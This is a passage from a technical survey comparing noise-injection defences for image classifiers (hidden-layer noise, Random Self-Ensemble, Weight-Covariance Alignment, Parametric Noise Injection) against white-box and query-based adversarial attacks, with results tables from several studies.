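Both defences also weaken quickly when the attacker can make larger changes to the image. With a limit of 1,000 queries, doubling SignHunt's L-infinity budget from 0.05 to 0.1 cut VGG19's accuracy from 43.2% to 7.9% with hidden noise and from 22.7% to 1.2% with input noise.

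Adversarial training and hidden noise work better together than either does alone. On a small ResNet20, accuracy under Square Attack with 1,000 queries was 32.5% with adversarial training, 37.6% with hidden noise and 77.8% with both. Under NES, it was 67.6% with adversarial training, 44.1% with hidden noise and 80.6% with both.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) tested the defence independently with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and 10,000 queries. It reports the share of attacks that succeed, so lower is better for the defender. Bandit is an attack that reuses earlier gradient estimates.

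| Network | Clean accuracy lost: input, hidden | Square succeeds: input, hidden | SignHunt succeeds: input, hidden | Bandit succeeds: input, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.78, 0.64 points | 89.8%, 70.9% | 73.7%, 45.1% | 46.6%, 57.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 1.06, 0.72 points | 81.6%, 71.8% | 66.3%, 42.7% | 49.5%, 46.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.9, 0.2 points | 85.9%, 77.5% | 64.5%, 58.0% | 53.2%, 67.5% |
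| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.51, 2.99 points | 55.1%, 54.4% | 66.3%, 51.7% | 32.4%, 40.8% |

The input noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in the first three rows and 0.02 for VGG-16. Hidden noise does better than input noise for the three residual networks, except under Bandit. For VGG-16, hidden noise reduced clean accuracy almost six times as much as input noise did and gave about the same protection against Square Attack, which is close to the opposite of Nguyen and colleagues' result for VGG19. The comparison is also slightly biased toward hidden noise, because Dashtbani and colleagues searched for the hidden-noise strength that worked best against most of the attacks but took the two input-noise strengths from earlier work.

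### When the attacker averages

Nguyen and colleagues also let the attacker submit each image ten times and average the scores, within the same limit of 10,000 queries. Under Square Attack, averaging reduced VGG19's accuracy from 27.1% to 3.2% with input noise and from 58.4% to 23.1% with hidden noise. ResNet50's accuracy under the averaged attack was also higher with hidden noise, at 21.1% compared with 13.3% for input noise.

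Averaging can also weaken an attack. Under NES with the same tenfold averaging, VGG19 kept 78.8% with input noise and 86.0% with hidden noise, compared with 58.0% and 77.9% without averaging. Each update needs ten times as many queries, and for NES the more accurate scores didn't make up for having fewer updates.

Dashtbani and colleagues fixed the number of attack steps instead, so averaging over ten queries gave the attacker ten times as many queries in total. On ResNet-18, this raised Square Attack's success rate from 58.9% to 71.6% against hidden noise and from 56.8% to 82.7% against input noise of 0.01.

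If the only goal is to mislead attackers who read scores, a defender can change the scores directly. Dashtbani and colleagues multiply all the scores by one random positive number before converting them to probabilities. This never changes the label, so clean accuracy stays the same. On the same ResNet-18 with tenfold averaging, Square Attack succeeded 42.5% of the time against their widest range of multipliers.

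Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, go further and avoid randomness. They argue that averaging removes random variation but not a consistent bias, so they alter the scores to point the attacker in a consistently wrong direction. Within 1,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded against 30.7% of their defended CIFAR-10 images, compared with 80.5% under input noise. Since both methods preserve the label, neither hinders an attacker who ignores the scores, while hidden noise offers some protection against such an attacker.

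### Is a deeper layer better?

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that noise in VGG19's deeper layers gives more robustness than input noise for the same clean accuracy. Their argument starts from how much noise each clean image can tolerate. Noise with standard deviation $s$ at layer $h$ shifts the lead by about $s\|\nabla_h \ell\|$, so an image can tolerate noise of roughly

$$\frac{\ell}{\|\nabla_h \ell\|}$$

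A designer who accepts losing 1% of the images can raise $s$ to the tolerance of the most fragile 1%. The disturbance an attacker will face is then $s$ times the gradient norm of the remaining images.

The best layer is therefore one where confidently classified images have large gradients and borderline images have small ones. Suppose a borderline image has a lead of 1 and a confident one has a lead of 10. If both have a gradient norm of 1 at some layer, the borderline image limits $s$ to about 1, and the confident image's lead varies by 1. Suppose that at another layer the borderline image's gradient norm is still 1 but the confident image's is 5. The limit on $s$ is the same, but an attacker working on the confident image faces five times as much disturbance. In VGG19, this measure was about the same in the first few layers as at the input, and higher in deeper layers.

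In the single-layer experiment, which used the same noise strength at every position, the best layer depended on the model and the attack. Under Square Attack, layer 12 was the best of the four positions in VGG19 and layer 15, the deepest, was the worst, while the vision transformer did steadily worse as the noise moved deeper. The best positions under NES were the same, layer 12 in VGG19 and layer 1 in the transformer. Under SignHunt, they were layer 15 in VGG19 and layer 4 in the transformer.

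These results show that adding noise at a deeper layer isn't always better when the noise strength is fixed. It could still be better at equal clean accuracy, because the same noise lowers accuracy less at a layer with smaller gradients. The transformer's mean gradient norm is almost three times as high at layer 1 as at layer 11, so layer 11 could probably take nearly three times as much noise before the scores varied as much as they do with noise at layer 1. A proper test would tune the noise at every layer to give the same clean accuracy and then attack each version.

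A designer has to repeat that tuning for each network. Dashtbani and colleagues chose noise strengths ranging from 0.35 for VGG-16 to 3.0 for ResNet-50. A setting copied from one network to another could easily be too weak to help or strong enough to do serious harm.

### Shaping the noise in an early layer

Preble and colleagues varied both the layer and the correlations between the noise on different activations in their small network for clothing images. To find the correlations, they ran clean and attacked versions of the training images through the network and recorded how the activations at the chosen layer changed. They then gave the noise the same covariance as those changes. The noise is therefore strongest in the directions that attacks move the activations, and retraining the later layers makes them less sensitive to movement in those directions.

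They compared this with two simpler designs of the same average variance. One keeps a separate variance for each activation but drops the correlations, and the other gives every activation the same independent noise. They ran each experiment ten times from new starting weights. Mean accuracy under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, was as follows at an L-infinity budget of 0.10:

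| Noise | At layer 1 | At layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 49% | 54% |
| Independent, separate variances | 56% | 37% |
| Independent, equal variances | 50% | 26% |

At layer 2, correlated noise more than doubles accuracy compared with plain noise. At layer 1, the correlations don't help at this attack strength, and independent noise with separate variances gives the best result in the table. Correlated noise did best at layer 1 only against the strongest attack, which had a budget of 0.20. Preble and colleagues suggest that attacks may target individual units in the first layer and groups of units in later layers, but they did not test this.

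Adding noise to a convolutional layer always worked better than adding it to a fully connected one. The best convolutional layer depended on the disturbance. Layers 1 and 2 were best against AutoPGD, and layer 3 was best against motion blur. Together with the VGG19 and transformer results, this makes it hard to recommend a single layer for robustness, even within one network.

Preble and colleagues also derived the correlations from pictures with plain Gaussian noise added, rather than from attacks. At a budget of 0.04, this gave 69% accuracy under AutoPGD, compared with 72% for correlations derived from AutoPGD itself. At 0.18, the figures were 33% and 25%. Gaussian noise on a picture reaches a hidden layer with covariance proportional to $JJ^{\top}$, so this version injects noise at layer 2 with roughly the correlations that input noise would have there, averaged over the training images.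 Part of the benefit of correlated hidden noise may therefore come from resembling input noise.

The direct comparison with input noise fits this reading. Input noise with a standard deviation of 0.45, used in both training and evaluation, did about as well as correlated noise at layer 2 against weak and moderate attacks but worse against strong ones. Combining weaker input noise (0.25) with correlated noise at layer 2 could beat either alone, particularly against strong attacks. In this combination, correlating the noise mattered less and clearly helped only against strong PGD and AutoPGD attacks.

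All of these white-box figures are probably too high. Preble and colleagues took their attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which has a wrapper for averaging over noise draws (EOT), but they describe no such averaging. It matters more than usual here because Gao and colleagues found EOT most useful against strong noise, and this noise is very strong. Its variance is 2.0 per activation, a standard deviation of 1.41, in a network whose hidden activations lie between −1 and 1.

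Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, gives some support to the ranking of the three designs at layer 2. At a budget of 0.16, it left 75% accuracy with correlated noise, 71% with separate variances and 59% with equal variances. But noisy scores interfere with Square Attack too, so an attacker who averages the scores over repeated queries could still narrow or reverse these gaps. Under PGD at a budget of 0.10, adversarial training kept 74% accuracy, more than any of the single-layer designs, while correlated noise at layer 2 kept 57%.

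### Learning the noise before the last layer

The correlated noise that Eustratiadis and colleagues learn just before the final linear layer belongs to a method they call Weight-Covariance Alignment (WCA). Their bound on the damage an attack can do shrinks as the noise in the scores grows, so they reward that noise during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C - \sum_i \ln\left(w_i^{\top}\Sigma w_i\right) + \lambda \sum_i \|w_i\|^2$$

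Here $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the ordinary classification loss, $w_i$ holds the final layer's weights for class $i$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise. Without the last term, which they also apply to the covariance, training could satisfy the middle term just by enlarging the weights. This wouldn't help, because larger weights amplify the attack as much as the noise.

Correlations help because they let the noise point along the weights. Suppose the final layer receives 32 numbers and the noise has a total variance of 32. Noise spread evenly across the numbers adds a variance of 1 to the score of a class whose weights have length 1, while noise concentrated along those weights adds 32. With ten classes, the same noise must add variance along ten sets of weights, so training has to balance them.

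On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with WCA had 93.2% clean accuracy, almost the same as without a defence. Although it never trained on adversarial examples, it scored 71.4% under ten-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and gradients averaged over 50 noise draws. A network with uncorrelated learned noise scored 55.9%, and the undefended network scored 3.9%. Learning the noise for a network with frozen weights gave 41.6%, so training the weights and noise together added about 30 points.

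The original results already gave reason to suspect hidden gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner treat it as evidence of them when an attack that uses no gradients beats one that does. Eustratiadis and colleagues checked for this with an attack that alters one to five pixels, and the gradient attacks did better. But in their own tests at 8/255, Square Attack, which also uses no gradients, left 49.0% accuracy, while a stronger version of PGD with 100 random restarts left 71.2%. Raising PGD's budget from 1/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points, which suggests that PGD was using its budget poorly.

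The same group later broke much of the defence. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, found that WCA and several other defences give the loss a rugged surface, on which the slope at one point says little about the best direction to move. EOT averages gradients over the network's noise at a single image. Their attack also averages over 16 slightly different copies of the image, which smooths out the bumps. With ten steps, it had these effects on WCA's accuracy on CIFAR-10:

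| Averaging | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| Over 16 noise draws | 58.4% |
| Over 16 nearby images | 61.1% |
| Over both | 53.3% |

With 100 steps, smoothing lowered WCA's accuracy from 58.6% to 37.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 39.0% to 10.8% on CIFAR-100. The networks were retrained for these tests, which may explain why WCA was already weaker under ordinary PGD than in the original paper. SE-SNN, a related defence with independent learned noise at the same late position, fell to 12.5% on CIFAR-10.

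Noise can make an attack less effective even when the attacker averages, because the attacker and the defender use different draws. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, analyse this for networks whose scores are linear in the input. Let $m$ be the lead over a rival class on the defender's draws, $g$ the gradient of that lead, and $\alpha$ the angle between the attack and the direction that reduces the lead fastest. The attack reaches the boundary with that class only after travelling

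$$\frac{m}{\|g\|\cos\alpha}$$

If the shortest path to the boundary is 0.4 long and the attack moves at 60 degrees to that path, it has to travel 0.8 to reach the boundary. The attacker can reduce the angle by using more noise draws, but some error remains with any finite number of draws.

This effect adds almost nothing when the noise is injected just before a linear final layer. The scores are $W(f(x)+z)+b$, where $f(x)$ is the noise-free input to that layer and $z$ is the noise. The gradient of the lead over a fixed rival class doesn't contain $z$, so an attacker with the weights can set $z$ to zero and compute it exactly. The noise can still disturb an attack that follows the gradient of the usual logarithmic loss, because that gradient depends on the noisy class probabilities. The attacker can avoid this by following the gradient of the lead instead, without averaging over draws. The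 attacker then only has to push the image far enough past the boundary that the noise rarely restores the right label.

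## Noise before every convolution

Random Self-Ensemble (RSE), proposed by Liu and colleagues, adds noise before every convolution, starting with the image itself. An attacker who has the weights can easily cancel noise added just before a linear final layer, but earlier noise is harder to remove. Because it passes through nonlinear layers, it shifts the average output as well as spreading the outputs out, so an attacker who switches it off computes the gradient of a somewhat different network.

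### The algorithm

VGG16, the network in most of the RSE experiments, has 13 convolutions, so RSE gives it 13 noise layers. The first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the image, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. The other twelve add noise of 0.1 to the activations. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a training image and its label.
2. Draw fresh noise for every noise layer.
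3. Run the noisy network, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights with that noise in place.
4. Update the weights.

To classify a new image, RSE runs the network several times (50 in the main experiments) with fresh noise in every layer, adds up the class probabilities, and returns the class with the highest total.

The designer sets the noise strengths by hand and uses one value for all the inner layers, even if their activations differ in scale. Liu and colleagues tried 0.05 on the image with 0.02 inside, then 0.1 with 0.05, then 0.2 with 0.1. Stronger noise raised accuracy under strong attacks and lowered it under weak ones. They chose the strongest pair for VGG16, but used 0.1 throughout for ResNeXt, a residual network. RSE doesn't cap the weights before the inner noise layers, so training can enlarge them to offset some of the inner noise, but it can't offset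 the noise on the image.

### Why the noise has to be there in both phases

Liu and colleagues also took a VGG16 trained without noise and switched on the noise layers only for prediction. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell to about 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Each prediction was still averaged over noise draws, but averaging can't correct the prediction when the network gets most draws wrong.

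The size of the noise explains much of this. Byun and colleagues found that noise of 0.02 on the image alone lowered a ResNet-20's clean accuracy from 91.34% to 87.56% when the network had never trained with noise. RSE's image noise is ten times stronger, and twelve more noise layers follow it. According to Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Perturbation-based Defenses*, a network needs to train with the noise to reach any reasonable accuracy once the noise exceeds roughly the standard deviation of the numbers it is added to.

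Training with the noise and predicting without it keeps the network usable but makes it easier to attack. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the network's accuracy dropped under smaller attacks than full RSE could withstand. Some of that difference may arise because a network without noise at prediction gives the attacker exact gradients.

### The Carlini-Wagner results

Liu and colleagues tested RSE mainly with an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack that they had adapted to the noise. The attack looks for the image $x'$ that minimises

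$$c\,g(x') + \|x'-x\|_2^2$$

where $g$ is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival, which the attack stops reducing once the label has changed. The constant $c$ sets how much the attack values a wrong label relative to staying close to the original. A larger $c$ makes it accept larger changes. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, accuracy under each defence was:

| Value of $c$ | RSE | Noisy training images and a capped ReLU | Defensive distillation | Single-step adversarial training | No defence |
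|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90.00% | 75.06% | 49.88% | 27.00% | 30.38% |
| 0.03 | 86.06% | 47.93% | 17.69% | 9.81% | 8.93% |
| 0.06 | 79.44% | 30.94% | 4.56% | 4.13% | 5.06% |
| 0.1 | 67.19% | 20.69% | 3.13% | 3.69% | 3.56% |
| 0.2 | 34.75% | 13.50% | 1.44% | 1.44% | 2.19% |

Comparisons at equal $c$ can mislead because the constant doesn't limit distance. Suppose the lead falls steadily at a rate $s$ per unit of distance, and the boundary is a distance $d$ away. The attack then reaches the boundary only if $c \ge 2d/s$. With $d = 0.5$ and $s = 10$, it needs $c = 0.1$. Halving every score the network produces leaves all the labels and boundaries unchanged, but it reduces $s$ to 5, so the attack needs $c = 0.2$. A network can therefore look more robust in this table just because its scores are smaller.

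RSE still does far better than no defence when measured by how far the attack must move an image. At an average L2 distortion of 0.21, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time against the undefended VGG16 and about 20% of the time against RSE. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that at $c = 1.0$ the attack had to move images by 0.87 against RSE and 0.27 against a plain VGG16.

The other defences in the table were weak. Carlini and Wagner had already broken defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The adversarial training in the table used examples from a single gradient step and did slightly worse than no defence at three of the five settings. A stronger defence, adversarial training with PGD, appears only in a separate graph. Liu and colleagues report that it did slightly better than RSE but took about ten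 times as long to train.

### Stronger attacks on RSE

Dziedzic and Krishnan attacked RSE with PGD and expectation over transformation (EOT). Ten averaging steps lowered RSE's accuracy by about 10%. Further averaging reduced accuracy by progressively less, consistent with the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule for averaging.

The test shows that plain PGD had overstated RSE's robustness, but a better attack might still lower the remaining accuracy. Gao and colleagues' results on input noise suggest that even plain PGD averages out some of the noise over its many steps, so the gap between PGD with and without EOT may understate how much the noise hindered the attack. More EOT also can't fix a poor loss or step size, or smooth a rugged loss surface, the weakness that undid much of Weight-Covariance Alignment's apparent robustness.

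Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) independently tested the published RSE network in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. For randomised defences, their white-box attacks used the expected gradient. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. BIM is PGD without the random start. The transfer attack runs BIM on a substitute network and tests the resulting images on the target. NES, SPSA and NATTACK are query-based attacks that use the target's output scores and were allowed up to 20,000 queries. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

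| Network | Clean | BIM, white-box | BIM, transfer | NES | SPSA | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.6% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RSE | 86.1% | 23.5% | 60.0% | 79.7% | 78.7% | 48.6% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 64.9% | 55.8% |

Against the white-box attack, RSE has less than half the accuracy of PGD adversarial training at almost the same clean accuracy. Part of the gap may come from the networks, since RSE ran on a VGG network and both forms of adversarial training ran on a much larger Wide ResNet. The attack is also far outside the range where RSE had looked strong. Its budget of 8/255 can move an image by up to 1.74 in L2, while Liu and colleagues designed and tested RSE for L2 attacks with smaller distortions. RSE still raised the median L-infinity change that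 BIM needed to fool the network from 0.002 to 0.018, compared with 0.030 for PGD adversarial training. So the noise does more than hide gradients, though it moves the decision boundaries less than adversarial training does.

The white-box attack also beat every attack in the table that had no access to RSE's gradients. This is a good sign by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's test, because hidden gradients would tend to make the white-box attack do worse than the others. The transfer result is the more informative comparison, because noise also interferes with query-based attacks.

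The result is also odd because RSE did worse than the undefended network against these transferred images. Dziedzic and Krishnan had found RSE nearly perfect against images made on a plain VGG16. But those images were perturbed by at most 0.47 in L2, while Dong and colleagues made theirs on a TRADES network with a larger perturbation budget. Adversarial images from an ordinary network are evidently a poor test of RSE.

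Another comparison shows how much the choice of attack matters. In *Robust Ensemble Model Training via Random Layer Sampling Against Adversarial Attack* (2020), RSE on a ResNet-50 scored 91.2% under Carlini-Wagner and 45.8% under PGD. The undefended network scored 41.7% and 36.4%, so neither attack was strong and the absolute scores are of little use. However, RSE improved accuracy by 49.5 points under Carlini-Wagner and 9.4 under PGD. Carlini-Wagner searches for the nearest misclassified image, where noise most easily restores the right label, while PGD can use its whole perturbation budget.

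### What RSE's high scores against queries mean

RSE beat both forms of adversarial training under NES and SPSA. Dong and colleagues attribute this to RSE's random predictions, which make the attackers' gradient estimates useless. These scores measure how hard it is to find adversarial examples with NES and SPSA, and are weak evidence of how many exist. BIM found adversarial examples for at least 56% of the test images on which NES failed to find any.

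The attackers' settings probably contributed. NES and SPSA compared scores at points only 0.001 away from the current image, and RSE's image noise is 200 times larger. NATTACK samples far more widely, with a variance of 0.1, and it left RSE with 48.6% accuracy, the same as PGD adversarial training. Qin and colleagues similarly found that larger trial steps helped the attacker against input noise.

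A service that only has to withstand queries may not need inner noise at all. Byun and colleagues compared RSE with very weak input noise on a ResNet-20, using attacks that see only labels. The attacks had 10,000 queries per image and an L2 budget of 1.0, and succeeded this often:

| | Undefended | Input noise, $\sigma = 0.01$ | RSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 91.34% | 90.57% | 83.40% |
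| Boundary Attack succeeds | 84.6% | 20.0% | 19.8% |
| Sign-OPT succeeds | 91.2% | 22.8% | 18.7% |
| HopSkipJump succeeds | 89.2% | 22.7% | 23.4% |
| GeoDA succeeds | 76.5% | 12.4% | 20.5% |

The two defences are about equally robust, but RSE loses seven more points of clean accuracy. The table may slightly understate RSE's robustness, because some of the "successes" are probably images that it misclassifies without any attack. Sign-OPT's success rate against it stayed at 18.7% when the query budget rose from 2,000 to 10,000. A much larger budget might also change the ranking, since weak input noise failed when HopSkipJump could average over 200,000 queries.

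### Every convolution, the first one only, or the inner ones only

Dziedzic and Krishnan trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with different strengths of noise at the first layer and at all the later ones, then attacked each version with the Carlini-Wagner attack adapted to noise. Noise before every convolution gave much higher accuracy than noise before the first convolution alone. Raising the first-layer noise to 0.3 didn't close the gap. Adding noise only at the later layers also did worse than adding it at every layer. They conclude that high robustness requires noise in all the intermediate layers.

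Training can absorb all of RSE's noise except the noise added to the image, which may explain the poor result with inner noise alone.

The reason inner noise adds so much robustness beyond image noise is less clear. Inner noise may regularise the later layers, or it may only make the gradient noisier and the attack less accurate. The EOT test can't distinguish between these explanations, because it measured how much accuracy fell when the attack averaged gradients only for full RSE, not for the version with noise at just the first layer. If averaging reduced full RSE's accuracy more, part of its lead would disappear.

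The comparison also fixed the noise strengths and let clean accuracy vary, so it doesn't show which placement gives the most robustness for a given loss of accuracy. The noise at the inner layers was switched on or off as a group, so the comparison can't show whether noise before three or four well-chosen convolutions would have worked as well as noise before all 13.

### One noisy layer or many

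Dziedzic and Krishnan present their result as evidence against PixelDP, arguing that noise in a single layer "is actually ineffective in practice". Lecuyer and colleagues, who designed PixelDP, consider one calibrated noise layer sufficient.

Lecuyer and colleagues mean that adding noise at one layer is enough for a robustness guarantee to hold at the network's output. This is a theorem, so no measurement of accuracy under attack can contradict it. Dziedzic and Krishnan, however, describe measured accuracy, for which the theorem gives only a lower bound.

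Their placement experiment doesn't test PixelDP's usual design either, which adds noise after the first convolution. The experiment's single noise layer comes before that convolution, so it is input noise, as they point out. The experiment includes no network with one calibrated internal noise layer.

The existing measurements for such a layer look better than "ineffective". PixelDP roughly matched Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network against moderate L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, and RSE came close to an adversarially trained network using the same method in Liu and colleagues' own Carlini-Wagner test. The architectures and attack settings differed, so these results don't establish which scheme is better, but they show no sign of a large gap.

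RSE could have its own certificate. Its first noise layer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2 to the image, where the sensitivity is exactly 1, and everything after that layer, including the twelve inner noise layers, counts as post-processing. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, PixelDP's formula matches this amount of noise to L2 attacks of size $0.2/2.54$, or about 0.08. An image would be certified at that size if its average scores, with their margins of error, passed PixelDP's check. The inner noise affects this guarantee only through the scores. To count it towards a larger certified size, a designer would have to bound the sensitivity of the layers before it, which RSE does not do.

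One noise layer is enough for a proof of robustness, so adding more is justified only if it improves accuracy under attack. Dziedzic and Krishnan's experiment is evidence that the extra layers improve on input noise alone, but it is still an open question whether they improve on one calibrated internal layer.

### Adding adversarial training

RSE and adversarial training change a network in different ways, so Dziedzic and Krishnan combined them. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD examples and a noise strength of 0.1 in every noise layer, including the first. They compared the combination with RSE alone, adversarial training alone, and Rakin and colleagues' method, which adds learned noise to the weights during adversarial training. The attacks were PGD with up to 1,000 steps and Carlini-Wagner with EOT, with $c$ from 0 to 100.

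On its own, RSE did worse than adversarial training under PGD, as in Dong and colleagues' benchmark. Under Carlini-Wagner, RSE did better only on heavily distorted images. The attack required similar distortions against both, 0.63 for RSE and 0.57 for adversarial training with $c = 0.4$. RSE combined with adversarial training beat adversarial training alone at every attack strength, and in most cases beat adversarial training with noise on the weights.

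The PGD result is less certain than the Carlini-Wagner result. Dziedzic and Krishnan describe using EOT with Carlini-Wagner in this comparison, but with PGD only in a test of RSE alone. If the main PGD attack didn't average over the noise, it was weaker against the noisy networks than against the one without noise, although its 1,000 steps would have partly compensated.

Adding noise can also make an adversarially trained network less robust. This happened with Yan and colleagues' vision transformer under AutoAttack, although that network had only one noise layer.

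## Learned noise in every layer, on activations or weights

RSE uses the same hand-set noise strength in all its inner noise layers, although some layers may tolerate far more noise than others. Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), from Rakin and colleagues, learns a separate strength for each layer during training, and the noise can be added to the weights, the activations or the input. PNI did better than plain adversarial training against the attacks its designers tested, but stronger attacks have since removed much of its measured robustness.

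### How training sets the strengths

Let $v$ be the table of numbers that receives the noise in one layer, such as its weights. Rakin and colleagues replace each entry $v_i$ with

$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the entries of $v$ and $\alpha$ is the layer's learned coefficient. If a layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. Making all the weights ten times larger makes the noise ten times larger too, so this scheme rules out absorption by simple rescaling. Training can still get rid of the noise by shrinking $\alpha$.

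The gradient that updates the coefficient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde v_i}\,\eta_i$$

with the sampled noise held constant. For small noise, the earlier second-order expansion gives the average of this gradient over many draws as $\alpha\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, where $H$ now holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to $v$. On training images that the network already fits well, the loss usually curves upwards, so the average is positive and gradient descent shrinks $\alpha$. In a ResNet-20 that Rakin and colleagues trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, all 20 coefficients ended between 0.001 and 0.009. The network had 92.11% clean accuracy and 0% under PGD.

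They therefore combine PNI with adversarial training and weight the losses on clean and adversarial images equally. They argue that too much noise hurts accuracy on both kinds of image and too little leaves the network vulnerable, so each coefficient settles in between. The gradient suggests how the adversarial loss can increase a coefficient. Training holds the adversarial image fixed while it updates $\alpha$. Because the attack searched for an image with high loss, adding noise can lower the loss on average by restoring the right label. Where that happens, $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is negative and gradient descent increases $\alpha$.

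The noise also has to be on while the training attack runs. When Rakin and colleagues switched it off for that step, one coefficient rose to 5.856 and the rest fell to 0.006 or less. Clean accuracy was only 71.00%, and accuracy under PGD was 18.11%. They attribute this to exploding gradients. Training may also keep increasing the noise because noise easily disrupts adversarial images made for a noise-free network.

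### Where the noise ended up

With noise on during the training attack, PNI on the weights of ResNet-20 learned these coefficients:

| Layers | Learned coefficient |
|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.146 |
| Next four convolutions | 0.081, 0.049, 0.097, 0.771 |
| Other 14 convolutions | 0.001 to 0.033 |
| Final fully connected layer | 0.001 |

Every coefficient started at 0.25, so training reduced the noise in 19 of the 20 layers and increased it only in the fifth. That layer accounts for about 93% of the sum of the squared coefficients. Training therefore produced something close to single-layer noise, even though the method can add noise to every layer. The fifth convolution may tolerate so much noise because it is inside a residual block, where the identity connection carries the block's input around it.

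This suggests that noise is most useful in early convolutions, which fits Preble and colleagues' finding that convolutional layers were better places for noise than fully connected ones. But a coefficient measures noise relative to the layer's own weights, and a small amount of noise can still matter where the loss is steep. Rakin and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would keep the noise in the first five layers, remove it from the others and attack the resulting network.

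### Input, activations or weights

Rakin and colleagues adversarially trained a separate ResNet-20 for each noise location. They attacked each network using seven-step PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and repeated the attack with the noise switched off.

| Location of the noise | Clean accuracy | PGD, noise on | PGD, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training alone) | 83.84% | – | 39.14% |
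| Input | 85.10% | 43.25% | 34.87% |
| Output of every layer | 85.22% | 43.83% | 33.93% |
| Input of every layer | 84.66% | 43.63% | 33.53% |
| Weights | 84.89% | 45.94% | 31.45% |
| Weights and layer outputs | 85.12% | 43.57% | 33.23% |
| Weights and layer inputs | 84.33% | 43.80% | 33.30% |

Adding noise to every layer's activations beats adding it to the input alone by less than 0.6 points. Weight noise does about two points better than activation noise, but the advantage disappears when the two are combined. Rakin and colleagues find the advantage hard to explain, but their intuition is that weight noise acts on each connection separately, while activation noise disturbs all of a unit's outgoing signals at once.

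The benefit of weight noise also depends on network size. The noise raised accuracy under PGD by 6.8 points in the standard ResNet-20, but by only 3.0 in versions with two or four times as many channels. In deeper networks of the standard width, the gain varied irregularly, from 1.4 points with 32 layers to 7.7 with 44.

### Is the attack just weaker?

With the noise off, every network in the table trained with noise does worse than the one from plain adversarial training. Weight noise gives the best score with noise on and the worst with noise off. This suggests that PNI doesn't work mainly by teaching the network better weights, since those weights should then do at least as well without noise as the ones from plain adversarial training. Noisy gradients may have weakened the attack during training as well as testing, leaving the network with easier examples to learn from.

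The noise-off test isn't conclusive, because it removes the noise from both the defence and the attacker's gradients. The pattern also doesn't hold for every network. In a 56-layer ResNet, the weights trained with PNI scored 41.6% with the noise off, compared with 40.1% for plain adversarial training.

Rakin and colleagues deny that PNI depends on weakened attacks, saying it shows none of the five warning signs of hidden gradients listed by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. When they increased PGD from seven steps to 100 on a ResNet-18, accuracy levelled off at 40 steps and stayed above that of plain adversarial training. They also tested adversarial images made on a noisy network against a plain one, and vice versa. Accuracy was 75.23% on the plain network and 75.13% on the noisy one, so images made with noisy gradients transferred about as well as those made without noise.

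PNI's results against the Carlini-Wagner attack are less encouraging. On ResNet-18, the attack had to move images an average L2 distance of 2.62 to fool the network with weight noise, compared with 2.39 after plain adversarial training. On a ResNet-20 with four times as many channels, the distances were 1.95 with weight noise and 1.97 without it, so PNI gave no improvement.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends attacking random defences by averaging gradients over noise draws. Taking more attack steps is an imperfect substitute, although Gao and colleagues broke several input defences without averaging.

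In *Learn2Perturb*, Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020) attacked PNI on CIFAR-10 using PGD with gradients averaged over 80 noise draws, and PNI kept 48.65% accuracy. Their 18-layer PNI network had scored 49.42% under ordinary PGD, so if they used the same network for both tests, averaging lowered its accuracy by less than a percentage point.

The loss-smoothing attack from Eustratiadis and colleagues, which averages over nearby images as well as noise draws, did far more damage. PNI's accuracy fell as follows:

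| Network and data | PGD, 10 steps | Smoothing, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothing, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 49.4% | 34.8% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 22.2% | 17.9% | 10.1% | 9.4% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 51.6% | 32.5% | 48.4% | 31.3% |
| Wide ResNet, Imagenette | 51.8% | 39.6% | 42.3% | 24.3% |

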